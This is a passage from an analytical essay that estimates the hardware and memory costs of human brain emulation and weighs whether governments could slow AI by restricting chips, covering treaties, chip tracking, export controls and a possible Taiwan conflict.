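The rate of progress matters about as much as the level of detail. A spiking model takes longer to become affordable at 10% growth than a model that needs 10,000 times as much computing power does at 30%. The waits in the last row assume a new kind of computer, because 10²² FLOP/s would use about $2,800 worth of electricity an hour even at the estimated efficiency ceiling for conventional chips.

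These cost estimates are too low if an emulation can't use the chips at full speed. An H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only in its tensor cores, and a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular to make good use of those. Its ordinary circuits do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Running the spiking model on those circuits would cost about $45,000 an hour and lengthen the waits by 7, 10 or 28 years. Feng and colleagues used an even smaller share of their hardware's capacity, sustaining 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on nodes with a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸, or about 1%.

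Memory may cost more than arithmetic. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 4 bytes, storing them all takes 400 terabytes. That would require 5,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, which would rent for $15,000 an hour, five times the cost of the arithmetic. The roadmap's larger figure of 8,000 terabytes would require 100,000 accelerators and cost $300,000 an hour.

Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the links between chips limit large simulations more than processing speed does. They cite estimates that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. They consider a human emulation with five compartments per neuron and only short-term changes in its synapses, so it could not form new memories. This emulation would need a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time. At $3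 an hour each, that many H100s would rent for $300,000 an hour.

How soon memory becomes affordable depends on which price trend it follows. If memory per dollar grows 40% a year, the price of $15,000 worth of memory would fall to $10 in about 22 years. If it grows 9% a year, as it has for memory on Nvidia's data-center GPUs, that would take 85 years. The roadmap projected that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes by 2019. At the prices Burke and colleagues reported for DDR5, that much memory cost about $30 million before the shortage and about $170 million in 2026.

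The computer also has to read the memory fast enough. If it reads all 400 terabytes 10,000 times a second, it needs about 1.2 million H100s just to move the data. If it reads each synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second, 120 would be enough in principle.

This suggests a cheaper design, in which an emulation that rarely reads each synapse keeps most synapses in ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Buying 400 terabytes of DDR5 would cost about $8.4 million at 2026 prices, or $240 an hour over four years, but only $43 an hour at prices from before the shortage. If updating synapses only when spikes arrive also reduced the computation to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 150 H100s could do it on their ordinary circuits for $450 an hour. The total would be roughly $500 to $700 an hour without further progress in chips.

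That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that simple neurons and 4 bytes per synapse are enough, and it leaves out the network needed to carry the spikes. Nobody has built such a machine for a human-scale emulation. If computing prices plateau, though, designs like this would be the main way to make emulation cheaper, so "never" in the table applies only if the software and the type of machine stay the same.

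### When would the first emulation arrive?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, combined guesses about hardware, scanning and neuroscience into a range of dates. The model generates 100,000 possible futures. In each one it draws a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrical activity within neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a future price trend that eventually levels off, and the years in which scanning and neuroscience succeed. Then:

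arrival date = latest of (hardware ready, scanning ready, neuroscience ready)

In the futures where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates runs from 2053 to 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Those dates leave out the 20% of futures in which emulation never arrives because computing stops getting cheaper too soon. Including them would move the middle date to about 2070. When Sandberg fitted the price trend to William Nordhaus's historical data instead, the share without emulation rose to 51%, and the middle date for the remaining futures was slightly earlier, at 2059. Sandberg warns that the results largely reflect his own guesses, but they show how sensitive the forecast is to when the price trend flattens.

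The budget limit matters a great deal if computing prices stop falling. At the H100's 2025 price, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is more than enough for a spiking model but about 260 times too little for a model that needs 10²² FLOP/s. If prices stayed at that level, uploads would probably remain unaffordable in most of Sandberg's futures.

But AI companies have since shown that buyers will spend far more than $1 billion on computing. The 10 million H100s needed to run an emulation at 10²² FLOP/s would cost $260 billion, about a quarter of what the world now invests in AI each year. The world's AI chips, equivalent to about 50 million H100s, could in principle run five of these emulations at once. A plateau would therefore not rule out a first detailed emulation, but it would keep emulations extremely rare. The model also has no spending limit for the scan, which could cost more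 than the computers.

As with human-level AI, a hardware overhang would make the change more sudden. In a quarter of the model's futures in which scanning or neuroscience is the last to be ready, $1 million could run billions of emulations as soon as the first one worked. If hardware is last, people will see emulated animals years before the first emulated human.

### When would emulations undercut human workers?

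Robin Hanson expected slower hardware progress to delay emulation only modestly. His *The Age of Em* (2016) explores an economy of emulated workers, and its central claim is that competition would drive their wages down to the cost of running them.

The argument depends on software being easy to copy. Suppose a job pays $50 an hour and an emulation that can do it costs $20 an hour to run. Somebody can make $30 an hour by starting another copy. As more copies compete for the work, the wage falls until it reaches about $20 and copying stops being profitable. This would happen even if most people refused to be copied, because a few hundred skilled and willing people could supply all the copies.

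Human workers can't live on a wage that keeps falling with the price of chips, so hardware prices would determine when emulations replaced them. The best-paid workers would face competition first. The table shows when a spiking emulation that costs $3,000 an hour today would cost no more than each of three hourly wages, assuming it works as fast as a person and wages stay the same.

| Human wage per hour | 49% growth | 30% growth | 10% growth | Plateau |
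|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 7 years | 10 years | 28 years | never |
| $50 | 10 years | 16 years | 43 years | never |
| $10 | 14 years | 22 years | 60 years | never |

An emulation would also need rest, which raises the cost of each working hour. Hanson suggests that an employer could avoid this by copying a rested worker, having the copy work for a few hours, and then ending it or retiring it to a very slow speed. Running an emulation faster could also save money. The 5,000 accelerators that hold its synapses have enough peak speed to run the spiking model five times as fast as a brain. If the links between them were fast enough, an hour of the emulation's own time would cost $3,000 instead of $15,000.

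Hanson assumes fairly free competition. Governments could set a minimum wage for emulations or limit copying, and whoever owned the only good scans could keep the price of their labour high. Employers would still be unable to pay less than the running cost for long, so if that cost levelled off at $3,000 an hour, nearly all human jobs would be protected from emulations. Emulation's dependence on hardware is also why Gwern is interested in chip factories as a way to delay it.

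It would not protect those jobs from AI. At Fable 5.2's list price, an agent's output costs about $7.20 an hour, so an emulation at $3,000 to $15,000 an hour would cost about 400 to 2,000 times as much. The comparison isn't exact, because current agents can't do everything a person can, but emulations would have to compete with the AI of their own time. Hanson's wage argument could apply to AI workers long before it applied to emulations.

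### Could emulation arrive in time to affect the transition to AI?

Emulation will probably come too late, since AI agents already finish tasks that take a person a working week. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s and expects it to cost tens of billions of dollars, but says the date could be off by 20 to 50 years and the cost by a factor of ten. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, so uploading a particular person would take longer.

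Advanced AI could speed up the research, but it could not remove the physical work. The Wellcome Trust expected that 20 electron microscopes would take about five years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 1,000 to 3,000 times as large, so scanning it in one year would take 100,000 to 300,000 microscopes. Swelling the tissue and using faster light microscopes would greatly reduce that number, but someone would still have to build thousands of instruments and treat more than a million blocks of tissue with chemicals.

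Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain, and neurons grown for experiments take months to mature. Even with AI doing all the thinking, the work would take at least several months, and more likely over a year, during which AI would keep improving.

Some people hope to make that transition safer by running many fast emulated copies of trusted people to oversee AI. But if each copy needs 20,000 GPUs, as Schons estimates for a simple human simulation, 1% of the world's AI chips could run only about 25.

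They would not be very fast either. A detailed simulation usually advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and its chips have to exchange spikes as it runs. At 100 times human speed, a step would last one microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to make one hop across LineShine's network. Spikes take time to travel between neurons in a brain, so some messages can arrive later, but not those between the closest neurons.

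Showing that an emulation can be trusted is harder than showing that it runs fast. Ordinary drugs can change a person's mood, memory and judgment by slightly altering synaptic chemistry, and small errors in an emulation's learning rules could do the same. These errors might take weeks to show, so the emulation's makers would have to test it for a long time before relying on it.

Emulation could still matter if governments stopped the development of more advanced AI for several years but allowed work on emulation to continue. The halt would have to last long enough for researchers to finish the scanning and the neuroscience. A plateau in chip prices alone would not provide that time, because AI companies could keep buying chips at the old price, and each emulated worker would need far more chips than an AI agent does.

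## Could governments keep computing from getting cheaper?

Governments could probably keep advanced chips scarce and expensive for several years, because so few factories make them. This would delay powerful AI by less than one might expect, since better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed for any given ability. No government has tried to make chips scarce and expensive for this purpose. Current measures that affect chip supply have other aims, and some lower prices.

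### An argument from 2012

In 2012 Gwern argued that states could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories:

1. Emulating a brain takes enormous computing power.
2. Computers will become that powerful only if chips keep improving.
3. Chips can keep improving only if a few very expensive factories do.
4. States can regulate those factories.

Some people wanted to slow progress in chips so that AI designed from scratch would be more likely to arrive before emulated minds, which they thought would be dangerous. Gwern expected slower progress to have this effect because emulation would depend mainly on hardware, while AI would depend mainly on better algorithms. He asked only whether the plan could work, and did not try to settle whether its supporters were right about the danger.

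Gwern argued that no state had ever tried to stop chips from improving, and that governments had in fact subsidised the research, so 60 years of steady improvement doesn't show that nobody can stop it. States have given up useful technologies before, as when Ming China ended its great sea voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. Regulation might drive chip making into many small factories, but their much higher costs would still slow progress.

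The computer scientist Anthony Berglas had already proposed a ban on making faster chips, in an essay dated 2009 to 2012. Berglas reasoned that a small team anywhere might write the software for an intelligent machine, but nobody can make advanced processors in a garage. He compared chips to nuclear fuel, which is much harder to make than a bomb that uses it. Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware, according to a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that Gwern quotes.

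### How the argument looks in 2026

Even a simple emulation would need about 5,000 accelerators, but a first emulation no longer depends on better chips. The world already has enough AI chips to hold some 10,000 simple emulations, if researchers knew how to build them. Freezing chip technology now would therefore keep emulation expensive but not prevent it.

Chip making has become even more concentrated since Gwern counted fewer than 14 companies behind most of the world's production. According to the online magazine Persuasion, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML builds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that AI chips depend on fewer than 20 fabs. States can regulate such an industry, and the United States already decides who may buy many of its products.

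Gwern was wrong to expect that AI would depend much less on hardware than emulation would. Developers trained today's AI on more chips than anyone owned in 2012, and it is now far ahead of emulation. A limit on chips is no longer needed for AI to arrive before emulation, and it would slow both.

Most people who now propose such limits want to slow AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty that would cap the computation used in training, track AI chips and ban dangerous research. *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls for a complete halt to producing new accelerators for training clusters. Its argument, which resembles Berglas's, is that ideas and code spread freely and data centers are easy to hide, but fabs are not.

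### How a limit wears away

*Keep the Future Human* gives the example of capping training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a cap limits how much computation a run can use, but models trained under it can still become more capable as developers find better algorithms. Cheaper chips don't change what a legal run can achieve, but they make an illegal one easier to afford and hide.

A limit on the number of chips also weakens as chips get faster. If speed per chip keeps growing 62% a year, eight accelerators sold five years from now will do the work of about 90 of today's. Regulators can avoid this by setting the limit in H100 equivalents, but algorithms will still improve, so training a given model will take less computing power. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if software improves threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

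At October 2026 rental prices, 10²⁷ FLOP cost about $760 million on chips running at peak speed. The table assumes that governments keep the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP while software improves threefold a year and price-performance grows 40% a year.

| Years after the cap begins | Cost of a training run at the cap | Cost of matching the best model first allowed | Cost of matching it if chip prices plateau |
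|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $760 million | $760 million | $760 million |
| 2 | $390 million | $43 million | $84 million |
| 5 | $140 million | $580,000 | $3.1 million |
| 10 | $26 million | $450 | $13,000 |

Over the same five years, a legal training run becomes 243 times as effective. To keep models from becoming more capable, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.

How much a price plateau helps depends on how fast software improves. Suppose inspectors can detect any secret project that costs more than $10 million. The next table shows how long it would take before a project costing less than that could match the best model initially allowed.

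| Yearly software gain | Price-performance grows 40% a year | Price plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.6-fold | 5.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.1-fold | 10 years | 45 years |

A plateau adds less than a year if software keeps improving threefold a year, but 35 years if software nearly stops improving. This is a good reason to combine a limit on chips with a ban on research, as Scher and colleagues propose. If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* also proposes both, with a limit of around eight unmonitored H100s per person, and concedes that AI won't need enormous computing power forever. A limit on chips would also slow software somewhat, because part of past progress came from ever larger training runs. A ban on research would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can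 check what researchers are thinking about.

Counting chips is also hard because a country could divide a secret training run among many small sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000, perhaps at 30% higher cost. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the fab onwards. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start immediately if governments let them in, while most of the less intrusive methods need years of development.

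### How long could rivals trust each other?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the trailing country cheated, it would need 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own program.

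This response time shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey, because they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. After two years, a cheating country would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The agreement then needs more monitoring:

minimum monitoring = temptation to cheat ÷ response time

Monitoring here is the expected number of discoveries per month if a country cheats. The temptation is ln(gain from successful cheating ÷ gain from cooperation), with both gains measured against an open race. In Gan's example it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month, so the response time has to be at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months the response time is shorter than that, and policing the agreement costs each country more than the agreement is worth to it.

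Gan chose the countries' gains and losses for illustration, so the exact date means little. The effect of computing growth is more informative. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement could last only 10.9 months. If prices stopped falling but spending kept growing at the same rate, computing power would double about every eight months. If the response time still started at 12 months, the agreement could then last about 24 months under Gan's equations. If both countries stopped adding chips, the response time would not shrink.

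Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, longer than a plateau would. Restricting only the weaker country's hardware does less. Halving the growth of its research capacity delays its catching up by 1.3 months, compared with 2.9 months for halving the rate at which it copies the leader.

Rival countries would first have to sign such an agreement. Gwern doubted in 2012 that China would, because its government depends on economic growth, distrusts international agreements and feels entitled to develop as the West did. Large chip companies would also lobby against any limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

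### Are chips like uranium?

Supporters of limits often point to nuclear weapons. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that as many as 20 countries might have them by 1964. Gwern counted only eight in 2012, and several countries had given up their weapons or programs. Countries that joined later also had cruder bombs than the American or Russian ones. Gwern concluded that states can control the most advanced version of a technology much more easily than a simple version.

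Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson, that the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed because nuclear weapons still spread. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about what an AI treaty has to achieve. Slowing the spread is enough if the aim is to gain time, but not if a single unrestrained project could cause a catastrophe.

Chips are also harder to control than nuclear fuel. Companies already own millions of them and use them for ordinary business. Enough older chips can do the work of newer ones, so a country that cannot make the best chips can still train large models. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays the same.

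The nuclear record also suggests that states are reluctant to enforce a limit by force. In the late 1940s, some Americans wanted to stop the Soviet bomb with an ultimatum or an attack, but their government declined. Gwern is almost certain that no government would go to war over chip factories to delay AI, since its danger is much less obvious than the bomb's.

### Who would bear the cost?

Gwern's own main objection was that a limit would keep processor prices from falling below a certain level. This would hurt people in poor countries most, and slower economic growth leads to more deaths. *We need a hardware moratorium now* accepts that a halt would cost trillions of dollars and disrupt weather modelling and medical imaging, but argues that existing chips would keep working.

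This reply holds for about three years. The stock of AI chips has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so most chips are new. If each chip lasts five years and production stopped today, 6% of current computing power would be gone after two years, 15% after three, 38% after four, and all of it after five. Owners would run old chips for longer, but if the halt continued, people would eventually lose services they already use.

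The effect on poorer users would depend on which chips governments restricted. A general halt to better chips would make phones and computers more expensive than they would otherwise be. A halt limited to AI accelerators could make phones cheaper at first, because memory factories could supply more to phone makers, whom AI companies have been outbidding. Better software would also keep making existing AI abilities cheaper, although a halt that raised the price of renting chips would offset some of that.

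### What governments already do

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly for military reasons. The controls made legal computing about three times as expensive for Chinese buyers, judging by the H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China. They probably lowered prices a little for buyers elsewhere, who faced less competition for scarce chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that wider controls might lead China to expand its own chip production sooner, which would add to world supply.

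Chinese companies could avoid the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The bureau did not say how much computing was involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

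The rule should raise rents for Chinese customers and lower them for others in the same data centers. Its effect on prices isn't yet clear, because the rule is recent and took effect just as signs of a glut were appearing.

Local voters in the United States can also limit the supply of computing. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that they sided against data centers in nearly every such measure in November 2026. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in 10 states. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. Fewer sites tend to raise rents, but can also lower the price of new chips, since companies with nowhere to install them order fewer. Developers can often build elsewhere, so the effect on world prices is probably small so far.

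Subsidies for fabs lower the price of AI computing, but only slightly. According to Gwern, New York State contributed about $1 billion to a fab whose first stage cost at least $4.6 billion, and the US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing. If a government paid a fifth of the cost of a 2nm fab, each $30,000 wafer could be about $1,900 cheaper. But an accelerator would cost only about 0.1% less, because the silicon makes up less than 2% of its price. Subsidies matter more for increasing the number of fabs and spreading them across countries.

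For the same reason, a tax on wafers would do little to make computing expensive. To have much effect, a government would have to tax accelerators directly or limit how many the fabs may produce.

### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop the supply of advanced chips without anyone intending to slow AI. The world would keep its existing chips, but its total computing power would stop growing. At the recent growth rate, one year without new chips would leave the world with 38% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and two years would leave it with 15%.

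Rents would almost certainly rise, though nobody can say by how much. In 1993, fear of a shortage more than doubled the spot price of memory, and a halt at TSMC would cause an actual shortage. Phone and computer makers also depend on TSMC, so a halt there would hurt ordinary buyers more than a planned halt limited to accelerators.

Recovery would take years. Samsung and Intel make advanced chips elsewhere, and TSMC has factories abroad, but expanding a fab takes about two years, and catching up on a new process takes at least five. If prices then resumed their old decline, the interruption would delay affordable uploads by roughly as long as it lasted. The effect on AI would depend more on when the conflict began. At the recent pace, AI could complete year-long tasks by autumn 2028, and a conflict after that wouldn't delay the milestone.

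A conflict would also be a poor substitute for an agreement, because researchers would keep improving algorithms on the chips they had, and rival governments would be unlikely to admit each other's inspectors. Those governments would have strong reasons to reserve scarce chips for military AI, so civilian projects might slow down the most.
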